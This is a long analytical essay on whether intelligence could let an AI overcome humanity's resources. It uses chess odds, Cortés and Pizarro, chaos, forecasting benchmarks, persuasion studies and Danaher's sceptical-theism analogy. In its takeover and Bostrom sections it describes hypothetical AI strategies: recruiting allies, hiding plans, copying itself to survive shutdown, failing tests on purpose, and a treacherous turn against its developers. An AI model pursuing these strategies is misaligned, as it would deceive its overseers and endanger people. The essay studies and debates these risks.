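So titotal was right that resources can beat skill, but the experiment made this look much easier than it is. The handicap that skill can overcome is also still growing, and Kaufman expects the odds programs to keep improving faster than engines do at ordinary chess.

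A draw is easier to get than a win. Participants in the $300 challenge found that Leela would usually accept a draw by repetition while it was far behind. In the discussion of Nakamura's matches, a player with an online rating of 2,082 posted three draws in a row against the rook-odds program. In two of them, the player locked the pawns together and shuffled the king between two squares for most of the game. Humans trying to keep control of the future might also welcome a stalemate, but an AI that expected its position to improve would have no reason to agree to one except to gain time.

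### Knowing how to use an advantage

An extra chess piece is worth more to a better player. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but only about 50 to an average eight-year-old. Small children lose pieces so often that starting with one more hardly matters, so titotal, as a child, regularly lost to a strong player who had given up a queen.

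The value of humanity's armies and factories would likewise depend on how well people used them. Some proponents suspect that humans are closer to the child, because they have never faced a more intelligent opponent and their institutions make bad mistakes even without one. A sceptic can answer that governments have centuries of practice at war, espionage and policing. But all of that practice was against other humans, so it is hard to know how much would carry over.

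A reader of titotal's essay offers a counterexample from strategy video games. On harder settings, the computer opponent often gets large amounts of free resources, and human players still beat it. The example shows that a big enough gap in skill can outweigh a big gap in resources when the richer side plays badly, as these programs usually do.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Yudkowsky and Soares use the Spanish conquest of Mexico to argue that humans might lose to a technology they could not have imagined. According to Johnson (2026), in *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*, they compare people today to an Aztec warrior who could not have understood a Spanish gun, "a stick where they point it at you and you die".

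In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020), AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses three stories from the same history to argue that an invader may not need such a technology.

Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons to conquer an empire of several million people. He entered its capital, Tenochtitlán, as a guest and took the emperor hostage. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. The people of the capital then drove the Spaniards out, killing many of them. Cortés came back in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, and took the city.

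Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He invited the emperor to a meeting, ambushed him, and gave orders through him and later through puppet rulers. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, set out to take the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He had largely done so by 1513, although some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

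Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally take over a large region quickly with technology and cunning better than the defenders', "but not that much better". In the comments on a later talk, he writes that, based on equipment alone, he would have expected the conquistadors to beat a force about ten times their size. The empires they defeated were about ten thousand times their size.

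### Why the conquerors won

The obvious objection is that disease was the main cause of the European conquests in the Americas. Readers of AI Impacts' essay pointed out that smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro and killed the emperor and his successor, which started the civil war. In Mexico, it wrecked the Aztec army's chain of command before the final assault. Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late 19th century, although many African states had weapons no better than the Aztecs'. Africans had immunity to the diseases that killed so many Native Americans, and Europeans had to wait for quinine to protect them from malaria.

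Kokotajlo first accepted part of this objection and added that the lesson might hold only in times of chaos. After reading three long histories, he withdrew the concession. In his favor, no epidemic helped Albuquerque, and by his account smallpox swept through Mexico only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage. But Albuquerque wanted ports rather than whole empires, and in Africa too, Europeans held coastal forts for centuries without controlling much of the interior. Perhaps a small force could gain a foothold through skill and better ships but needed an epidemic to turn that foothold into an empire.

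If disease was decisive, we can learn little about intelligence from the conquests of the Americas, since nobody planned the epidemics. A machine would be immune to human diseases, but biologists would have to judge whether it could make and spread one.

Local allies mattered at least as much as disease in Mexico. The historian Andrés Reséndez, in National Geographic's *The Aztecs from empire to AI*, compares the Aztecs to the mafia because they frightened some 400 city-states into paying tribute. Many of those states welcomed a chance to rebel. In the final assault, the Spaniards made up only about 1% of Cortés's army, which was roughly the same size as the army defending the city. By then Cortés had acquired enough resources that he was no longer outnumbered, so the battle is not an example of intelligence overcoming greater resources.

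In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argues that conquest is largely diplomacy, in which an invader persuades people that obeying it is a better bet than obeying its rivals. Each victory brings new allies for the next one. If each victory doubled its army, an invader with 500 soldiers would have 128,000 after eight victories. How far it gets would then depend less on its starting size than on whether it can keep winning.

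A conflict in which people can change sides is more like shogi, the Japanese form of chess, than chess itself. A captured piece leaves the board in chess, but in shogi the player who captured it can put it back into play as their own. titotal's method of exchanging pieces would not work in shogi, because exchanges don't use up either side's forces.

The claim that 500 men conquered an empire in two years leaves out most of the people who fought and most of the time it took. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk cites the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, which describes hostile local peoples seeking allies against whichever neighbour was strongest. The people of Tlaxcala, Cortés's main partners, had their own reasons for wanting Tenochtitlán to fall and enjoyed a favoured status afterwards. For years, the Spaniards governed through local rulers and existing systems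 of tribute and forced labour. Their control spread so slowly that, by the commenter's account, the last native rebellion in Mexico ended in 1933.

An AI without an army might recruit one from people who wanted help against their rivals. Kokotajlo suggests that people with AI advisers could fight people without them, and that the advisers could end up in charge of the winners. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies, and people could likewise lose control of their future to an AI that had helped them win a war. But while the AI still needed its recruits, they could abandon it, as some of Cortés's allies did.

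The Spaniards' weapons were less impressive than the image of a deadly stick suggests. In his talk, Kokotajlo says their guns took two minutes to reload and the Spaniards mostly fought with swords. Many of them gave up metal armour for the Aztecs' padded cloth, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. Before reading the histories, he guessed in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that steel armour mattered most, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns. The Aztecs killed many Spaniards and came close to wiping them out several times.

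This weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's use of the example, because guns, the Spanish advantage an Aztec could least have imagined, probably did not decide the war. But it helps Kokotajlo's argument. If somewhat better armour and tactics were enough, an AI might need only somewhat better drones, hacking and propaganda, rather than technology that would look like magic.

Kokotajlo thinks the missing factor was experience. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and the training to use it would have taken over Mexico. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent about a century building forts along the African coast. Pizarro seems to have copied Cortés's trick of kidnapping the emperor. The Incas, who were meeting Europeans for the first time, understood deception but didn't expect it in that form from so few men.

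Experience is different from intelligence, however, and these conquests can't show what happens when one side is much more intelligent, because Spaniards, Aztecs and Incas were all humans with no known difference in natural ability. Kokotajlo admits that no AI would have any experience of taking over the world, but suggests that intelligence might substitute for it. That is plausible for skills that an AI could learn from books or practise in simulations, but less so for judging what a particular ruler will tolerate, which the conquistadors learned partly by trial and error.

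The Spaniards' reputation for cunning may also come partly from their own accounts of the conquest. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, warns that the conquerors' letters and memoirs presented the war as just and the local people as childlike. Kellogg (2024), in *Introduction*, calls the conflict between Aztecs and Spaniards a subject of "much misinformation". The conquerors' accounts make it easy to overestimate how much of their success they planned.

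The examples of Cortés and Pizarro also raise a selection problem. When a listener asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo estimated that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas and starved. He said that those parties never found an empire to attack, and that the Aztec and Inca empires, the two largest in the Americas, both fell. This is a fair answer to the charge that he picked only the successes. But Cortés and Pizarro nearly starved too, and we can't infer from two victories with such narrow escapes how often the same plan would work.

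*Precedents for the unprecedented* also cites the British colonisation of Australia, in which a technologically stronger and better organised society faced small, scattered communities. The case shows how little regard a dominant side may have for the people it displaces, but it doesn't test whether intelligence can make up for a lack of resources, because the British Empire had more resources too.

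### What the board and the battlefield leave out

Some features of a real conflict would favour a machine more than chess does. Chess players can see every piece, but an AI could hide its plans and hardware. It could also invent new weapons during the conflict, whereas the kinds of piece in chess are fixed. Leela has to wait while its opponent thinks, and having 90 minutes helped the players in Jerusalem. People would not have that time against a machine that could act a thousand times before they answered its first move.

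A machine would also have ways to get resources peacefully. Mowshowitz's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that an AI could earn money and pay people to do things for it. The example given is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with 250,000 followers on Twitter and a cryptocurrency wallet nominally worth $51 million. That wallet owes a lot to human enthusiasm for a novelty, and selling so much of a thinly traded currency might bring in far less. But it shows that software need not stay poor. (Copying itself would give an AI numbers as well, which *AI could defeat all of us combined* treats as a danger even at a human level of ability.)

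Other features of a conflict with an AI would favour humans more than either comparison suggests. Cortés's men could eat local food and repair their own swords, but an AI would need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and for now its opponents run the industries that supply them. If it got rid of people before it had robots to do this work, it would cut off its own supplies. titotal adds that it is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile" fired at the building where the AI's servers are kept.

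Humans could use a missile against an AI only if they knew where to aim it and were willing to fire. Destroying one data centre would not stop an AI that had copied itself to many. Hospitals and banks might also depend on the AI by then, so people would harm themselves by switching it off. The longer it operated unnoticed, the more it could reduce its own dependence on humans and make them depend on it.

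How much the starting resources matter therefore depends heavily on when people find out that an AI is hostile. titotal imagines humans catching it early, with all the world's armies against it. A reader replies that no superintelligence would let humans learn of a conflict until it was already sure to win, and that detecting deceit is a contest of intelligence too. This goes too far, because an AI might have to act before it was ready, for instance if its developers were about to replace it. People can also find evidence of a plot by accident, or from a weaker AI that makes mistakes a superintelligence would not. Mowshowitz thinks a critic could fairly challenge several steps in the book's scenario, including the lack of a coordinated human response. But he expects that many people would suspect something was wrong and that their suspicion would not change the outcome much. His example is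 leaded petrol, which people kept using for decades despite clear signs that it was harmful.

The Aztecs knew about the Spaniards from the start and still had trouble deciding what to do. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* finds it very hard to say what Moctezuma, the emperor, could have done differently, even with centuries of hindsight. Killing Cortés and his men on the coast would have gained him time, but a larger expedition might have come for revenge. He also had no way to know how much these strangers mattered. A government that discovered an AI quietly gathering money and computers might face similar doubts, and it would have to settle them while the AI was still weak enough to stop.

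## Where does extra intelligence stop helping?

A machine with all the computers and factories it could use would still face limits. Nothing travels faster than light, and bacteria take a certain time to divide no matter how intelligent the observer is. Such limits rule out some plans. If people are already close to them, a more intelligent opponent would have little room to do better.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

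People play noughts and crosses perfectly because it is easy. They can also be near the best possible performance at a task that is too hard for anyone, such as predicting where a pinball will go. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) imagines a flat, frictionless table with three round discs at the corners of a triangle. Each disc has a radius of 2 cm, with a gap of 5 cm between discs. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible.

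Suppose two balls travel side by side towards the same disc, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disc is curved, they hit it at points where its surface faces in slightly different directions, and the difference is an angle of at least d/R. The bounce doubles this angle to 2d/R. By the time the balls have crossed the 5 cm to the next disc, they are at least L × 2d/R apart, so

new distance ≥ (2L/R) × old distance = 5 × old distance

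After N bounces, the distance between the two balls has grown by a factor of at least 5^N. An atom is about 10^-10 m wide and 5^12 is about 244 million, so an error of one atom's width becomes 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so one ball could hit the next disc in the middle while the other missed it. Better equipment can't eliminate the error, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain as its position becomes more certain. No player, however intelligent, can plan more than about 12 bounces ahead.

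Physicists call a system chaotic if small errors in it grow exponentially like this. Extra precision helps little in such a system, since a first measurement five times better adds only one bounce. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after about three bounces. With equipment a million times more precise, the same player could follow it for about 12. But a player who can plan 12 bounces ahead would easily beat one who can plan three. The calculation limits how good any player can be, but it doesn't show that people are close to that limit.

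Weather is chaotic too. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) reports that simulations of the atmosphere predict it fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the historical climate.

These results rule out one kind of story about superintelligence. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a machine in a sealed box that says something to its keeper, which slightly changes the keeper's tone of voice in the next conversation. The change in tone sets off a chain of events that ends with tiny factories making weapons. Nobody could plan such a chain, because at some point its outcome would depend on something chaotic.

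A capable agent rarely needs a plan that depends on predicting a chaotic system in detail. Heninger points out that professional pinball players mostly avoid the chaotic part of the table. They catch the ball with the flippers, then aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. A casino can predict its yearly takings without predicting where each roulette ball will land. People can also control things they can't predict, as a cyclist does by correcting for each bump and gust as it arrives.

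A fast machine's quick reactions would help it steer events, but steering also requires constant access to whatever is being steered. A machine that could send only one message before its developers switched it off would have to rely on a forecast of the message's effects.

The argument from chaos also applies to humans, who have built cities and won wars in a world full of chaotic systems. If chaos were enough to prevent a takeover, it should have prevented Cortés's conquest of the Aztec Empire. Four centuries ago, tomorrow's weather looked as unpredictable as next month's does now. A sceptic therefore also needs evidence that humans have already found most of what is predictable, which doesn't follow from chaos theory.

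### Waiting for experiments

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, discusses the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. He introduces the idea with the example of an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little by hiring more pilots. He lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent agent: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for instance, have plenty of ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them.

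Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop. Thinking and planning take six of those years, and waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond takes the other four. A machine that thought a thousand times faster than people would cut the six years to about two days, but the drug would still take four years, so the whole project would be only two and a half times faster. If the machine then became a million times faster than people, it would save about two more days.

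A machine could run many experiments at once, though, and choose better ones. Amodei argues that intelligence gradually makes it possible to get around most of the obstacles on the list, for example by inventing a test on cells that replaces a slower one on animals. In biology, some delays came from a shortage of ideas. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks that many more talented researchers could make discoveries of this importance at least ten times as often. That is a guess by someone whose company sells AI, but CRISPR is a good example. In the same essay, he rejects the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world within days.

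In a conflict, physical delays would affect both humans and the machine, but they would help the humans if the machine needed four years of laboratory work to make a weapon, because people would have four years to notice. Delays would help much less against a machine that could get what it wanted by predicting events, persuading people or breaking into computers, since none of these requires much waiting for experiments. Two computer scientists have argued that people are already close to the limit in predicting events and persuading others.

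### Power, tools and irreducible error

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, and to spread about as slowly. They think the important question is how much power AI systems will have to change their environment, not how intelligent they will be. Like critics of the comparison with chimpanzees, they credit human power to knowledge and tools more than to brains. To them, AI is another such tool, so human ability isn't fixed by biology and will rise as AI improves.

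Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the capabilities of AI will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous power, whereas those who fear superintelligence mostly doubt this and try to make powerful systems want the right things. (Their policy advice, which a later section covers, follows from that difference.)

They also argue that games such as chess are misleading. Machines beat people at chess because it rewards very fast calculation, but few real tasks do. When a real task does reward speed, as controlling a nuclear reactor does, engineers automate the fast part and people keep control of the whole. In many other tasks, performance is limited by irreducible error, the part of a prediction's error that no predictor can remove because the outcome is partly random or unmeasurable.

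The idea can be made exact with a common way of scoring forecasts, the Brier score. The penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Let p be the probability that the best possible forecaster would give, and q the probability that somebody actually gives. The average penalty is then

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

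If p is 70%, the first part is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and nobody can avoid it. A forecaster who says 60% adds 0.1², or 0.01, for a total of 0.22. Perfect judgement would reduce this forecaster's penalty by less than 5%.

But nobody knows p for an election, so we can't tell from a record of forecasts how much of the error was avoidable. p also depends on what a forecaster can find out. If a leaked poll moves the best possible forecast from 70% to 90%, the unavoidable error falls from 0.21 to 0.09. A machine that could read more than people, or read private messages, would therefore have a different limit on its accuracy than people do.

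On this basis, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason to think the best humans have reached the limit. It compares that assumption to seeing that the fastest human runs at 25 miles per hour and concluding that this is the speed of light. In 1980, the same reasoning would have put the limit at professional pundits. Then the political scientist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", ordinary people who consistently predict better than others, and teams of them with statistical tools did better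 still.

Performance can level off for years well below the achievable limit, as it did in predicting protein shapes. For years, the best programs scored around 40 out of 100 on the hardest proteins in a regular international contest. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold scored 87.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that they never treated the limit as a fixed number. Better polls lead to better forecasts, and AI can help human forecasters improve too. They argue that forecasting, unlike chess, benefits little from huge amounts of computation, so a trained team with simple tools can reach nearly all of the achievable accuracy.

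The reply makes Narayanan and Kapoor's view more plausible but harder to test. If people's tools include AI, they may match the machine by copying its answers. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this is more or less what happens in chess, where a person working with an engine can hardly do better than defer to it. And in a conflict with a hostile AI, people could safely use only the AI tools they had reason to trust.

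Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, whose argument AI Impacts discusses, also expect people with AI tools to be able to compete with a superintelligence. They claim that intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones, because detailed prediction soon becomes impossible and everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. Their evidence is that doctors, lawyers and economists in Sweden have higher measured cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, whose jobs involve planning further ahead. But the same figures would result if leaders needed charm as well as intelligence and few people had a lot of both. AI Impacts concludes that the advantage of a superintelligence might be smaller than people expect, but probably not close to zero.

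Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, and they don't claim to know what comes after the advanced AI they describe. So even if they are right about the coming decades, their essay doesn't show that a superintelligence would lose a war.

### Can machines predict events better than people?

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, which both people and AI systems can enter. An AI came third in spring 2026. By 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer contest (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). One of them went on to win, the first AI to do so, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human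 forecasters on social and political questions.

In a contest with many entrants, someone can win by luck. Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots (automated AI forecasters). It selects the bots by their results on other questions and hides the professionals' answers from them. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. A negative score means that the professionals did better. The scores in this table come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last column converts each score into the probability that the bots would have given to an outcome the professionals rated at 50%.

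| Round | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 50% |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

In the year before the spring 2026 round, the professionals' lead fell from about 20 points to just over one. In the summer it was 0.26 points. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Individually, though, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four still did in the summer.

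The teams may still have differed slightly. In the spring, when both answered the same 99 questions, Metaculus put the range of plausible true scores at −4.87 to 2.37. This means the probability the bots typically gave to what happened might have been anywhere from about 5% lower than the professionals' to about 2% higher. That rules out a large lead for either side on questions of this kind, but not a small one.

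The first prediction has held so far, because the bots haven't clearly outperformed a trained team. But the two teams could be tied because both have reached the limit, or because the bots are on their way to overtaking the humans. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the score should stay close to zero as AI improves at other tasks. A clear lead for the bots over several rounds would count heavily against them. The results weren't pure luck, since a team of all 274 bots in the summer round scored −12.08. This shows that forecasters can do much worse than the best ones, but not how much better than the best it is possible to do.

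The questions also cover much more than geopolitics. For example, one asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first three months of 2026. The questions have clear answers within a few months, and participants usually can't change the outcome.

Another comparison, ForecastBench, gives a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the statistical estimate it uses to compare them with newer systems becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this method and says that language models haven't matched the company's superforecasters in its own work. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the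 result because it sells those superforecasters' predictions, and it admits that its sample is small.

A planner needs conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen *if* it does one thing rather than another. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on these about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary forecasts. Experts he consulted thought that AI had improved since then but was still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is now testing systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes. The results will be better evidence of how well a machine could plan than another round of election forecasts would be.

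Alexander also mentions that the best humans and the best AI systems have both been wrong about AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and an AI solved one in September. One such surprise proves little, but forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. Errors that keep going in the same direction are not random, so at least some are avoidable. If humans and machines tied at forecasting AI progress, it would only mean that both had missed the same thing.

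*Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* predicts that AI will become only slightly better than people at forecasting. When two top sports teams meet, the result is close to a coin flip, and even a superintelligence might do little better than give the higher-ranked team a 60% chance of winning. That seems likely for a single match, but a small advantage can help a lot when it is used often. Suppose a machine wins 51% of its bets at even odds and stakes 2% of its money each time. After 10,000 bets, it would typically have about seven times its starting money. The advantage would help very little if opponents noticed it and refused to bet, or if the machine's future depended on one battle.

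### Can machines talk people into harming themselves?

In some accounts of AI takeover, a machine persuades the people guarding it to let it out. It might do this by simulating a particular guard's brain, trying thousands of sentences on the copy, and using the one that worked. Chaos makes this look very difficult. Single neurons can behave chaotically, and AI Impacts estimates that the resulting errors grow large in under a second, so even an excellent copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original. Heninger and Johnson suggest that this might prevent a superintelligence from gaining precise, long-term control over a person.

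Fraudsters can manipulate people without a copy of their brains because many people respond in similar ways to fear, flattery or a story about a relative in trouble. Experiments would be needed to find out how much better than a human a machine could become at this.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that many persuasion experiments require people to give up very little. In one evaluation of language models, participants in some tests only had to say whether they believed a claim. In others, they had to give a £20 bonus to charity, and people often donate their own money anyway. These tests may measure a real skill, but they don't show whether a machine could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

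*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, December 2025) reports one of the largest experiments so far on AI persuasion. In it, 19 language models tried to change the minds of nearly 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. A model trained and instructed to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and more than a third of the effect of a conversation remained a month later. The models' main advantage was that they could produce many factual claims quickly, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Tailoring the message to the individual helped much less. The effects are large for politics, where a typical campaign advertisement changes very little, but participants lost nothing by changing their minds.

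In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the debates where the two differed in persuasiveness. Again, participants were only giving an opinion.

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, comes closest to testing the second prediction. Some of its 1,242 participants took a quiz and could earn more by answering correctly. Either a language model or another person, who could earn a bonus for succeeding, tried to steer each quiz taker towards a right or a wrong answer. Quiz takers followed the model's advice about eight percentage points more often than a human's. When the model argued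 for wrong answers, their accuracy fell by about 15 points, and they earned less.

These people did act against their own interest, but only because they didn't know the right answer, and they lost little. Tricking someone about a quiz question is easier than getting a guard to open a door that the guard knows should stay shut. The machine also beat only ordinary participants at deception, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about trained persuaders. The result is evidence against the idea that ordinary people are near the limit of persuasion, but the prediction remains largely untested. Testing it properly would be unethical, because it would mean trying to persuade people to do themselves serious harm.

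A machine might not need to be much more persuasive than a good fraudster if it could talk to enough people. Suppose it has one chance in a thousand of persuading any given person to do something dangerous. If it approaches 5,000 people independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or more than 99%. One is enough if the machine can use anyone who agrees. But if it has to persuade two particular guards who decide independently, its chance is one in a million. A limit on a machine's persuasiveness would therefore protect a vault that needs both guards' keys much better than it would protect the public from fraud.

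### Breaking into computers

Hacking depends much less on chance than an election does. A program given the same input under the same conditions normally does the same thing, so a hacker with a copy can try an attack thousands of times in private and see at once whether it works. AI systems learned to play Go and prove theorems under these conditions, so if machines go well beyond human ability anywhere, we would expect them to do so here.

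In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so much better at hacking than earlier ones. The company let selected organisations use it to make their software safer. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws in programs, which means turning them into working attacks. This jump was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

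The distinction matters because an attacker usually has to both find a flaw and exploit it. A model that is better only at exploiting flaws is most dangerous when somebody has already found one and the software's owners haven't yet repaired it, because it shortens the time they have to do so. A model that was much better at finding flaws could attack systems whose owners didn't know about them. Seven months is also a modest lead compared with a superintelligence's, since it means reaching a certain level earlier than expected, not passing the best human hackers by a wide margin.

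Irreducible error offers little protection here, but the number of flaws left in the software does limit what an attacker can do. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair those flaws. For a small, important program, they can sometimes prove mathematically that it does what its specification requires, so that not even a superintelligence could make it do anything else. But such a proof doesn't cover a mistake in the specification, a fault in the hardware, or an employee who gives the password to a caller claiming to be from technical support.

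## Is "it would find a way we cannot imagine" a sound argument?

Suppose a company proves mathematically that its software has no flaws. A hostile machine could still bribe an employee or, if the company prevents that, tamper with a shipment of chips. A sceptic who keeps ruling out such routes will eventually hear that a superintelligence would find one that nobody has thought of. Ruling out more routes cannot refute this claim. Critics reply that nothing can support a claim if nothing could count against it.

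Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that the case made in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is unfalsifiable. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they aren't neutral. They don't ask for a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about superintelligence and none about earlier systems. They describe the book's method as "more theology than science". Most of their essay is about what AI systems will want, not what they will be able to do.

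John Danaher, an Irish legal scholar and philosopher, had developed the comparison with theology ten years earlier and more sympathetically. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), he takes the risk from AI seriously and wants to "debug" the argument for it. His comparison begins with an old debate about God.

### The fawn in the forest fire

The evidential problem of evil concerns how far suffering counts as evidence against a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil* sets out an influential argument by the philosopher William Rowe. In Rowe's example, lightning starts a forest fire, and a fawn is burned and lies in agony for several days before it dies. A good God would allow this only if it were necessary for some greater good, or to prevent something at least as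 bad. Rowe can't find any good that would justify it, infers that there probably isn't one, and concludes that God probably doesn't exist.

Sceptical theists think human minds are too limited for that inference, though they often admit that they can't name the greater good either. The philosopher Stephen Wykstra compares people to a one-month-old baby, who has no idea why its parents let it suffer certain pains. Michael Bergmann objects that Rowe is generalising from a sample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* compares Rowe to a gardener who has grown only habaneros and draws conclusions about all hot peppers. Bergmann claims only that nobody has a good reason to think the goods people know of are representative, not that they are unrepresentative.

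This defence casts doubt on both moral decisions and scripture. Danaher imagines someone walking in the woods who finds a small child tied to a tree and bleeding. If suffering that looks pointless may serve a hidden purpose, the walker can't be sure that a rescue would be for the best. God might also have hidden reasons to lie in scripture. Some sceptical theists answer that God has commanded people to help one another, but then they need some way to know that the command is sincere.

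### Danaher's two conclusions

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage, could have almost any goal, and would probably want resources that people need. He also argues that testing the machine many times in a sealed environment, and releasing it only if it behaves well, could fail because an unfriendly machine would understand the purpose of the tests. It could behave well until it was too strong to stop and then act against people, which he calls a "treacherous turn". It could also hide its abilities by failing some of the harder tests on purpose. It might even let its developers shut it down if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals.

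Danaher compares this argument to sceptical theism. In both debates, a critic infers how things are from how they seem, and the other side replies that human minds are too limited compared with a far greater mind to support that inference. Sceptical theists use this reply to doubt that apparent evil is really evil, while Bostrom uses it to doubt that an AI's apparent kindness is genuine.

Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from this. The first is a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that a view must be wrong because it leads to absurd beliefs. If a machine can hide its intelligence, then a dangerous one may already exist. Danaher suggests that Google's self-driving car, or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, might be one. He also compares Bostrom's doubt to the philosopher David Hume's point that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume's logic is sound, but everyone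 rightly ignores it in daily life. On this view, people should keep testing AI systems carefully and trusting the results, as they do with other technology.

The other conclusion is that Bostrom's reasons support a stronger claim than his own. If tests can't reveal a machine's intentions, people should stop all AI research now and hope that no existing system has already turned against them. They couldn't justify continuing by pointing to the benefits, since a machine planning a betrayal might provide benefits first. Danaher adds that theists are better placed to judge God's intentions than AI developers are to judge a machine's. If God made everything, everything people observe is some evidence of God's intentions, whereas developers see a machine only in an artificial setting.

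Danaher doesn't choose between the two. He thinks the choice depends on how likely a scenario must be before people have to take it seriously, and that the standard in this debate was "absurdly low". He later conceded, in a summary for the IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, that he had pushed the Watson example too far, after the writer Kaj Sotala pointed out that people know a lot about how such systems work. Danaher still thought nobody would know what to look for when a machine first became able to deceive its makers.

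The comparison with Hume is the weakest part of the *reductio*. The sun has nothing to gain by rising for a few billion years and then stopping, but an agent that wants to get out of a test has an incentive to pass it. Employers discount good manners at a job interview because applicants have a similar incentive, but they don't suspect every applicant of fraud. Barnett and colleagues give the example of a coworker who brings home-made biscuits to the office. The coworker might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

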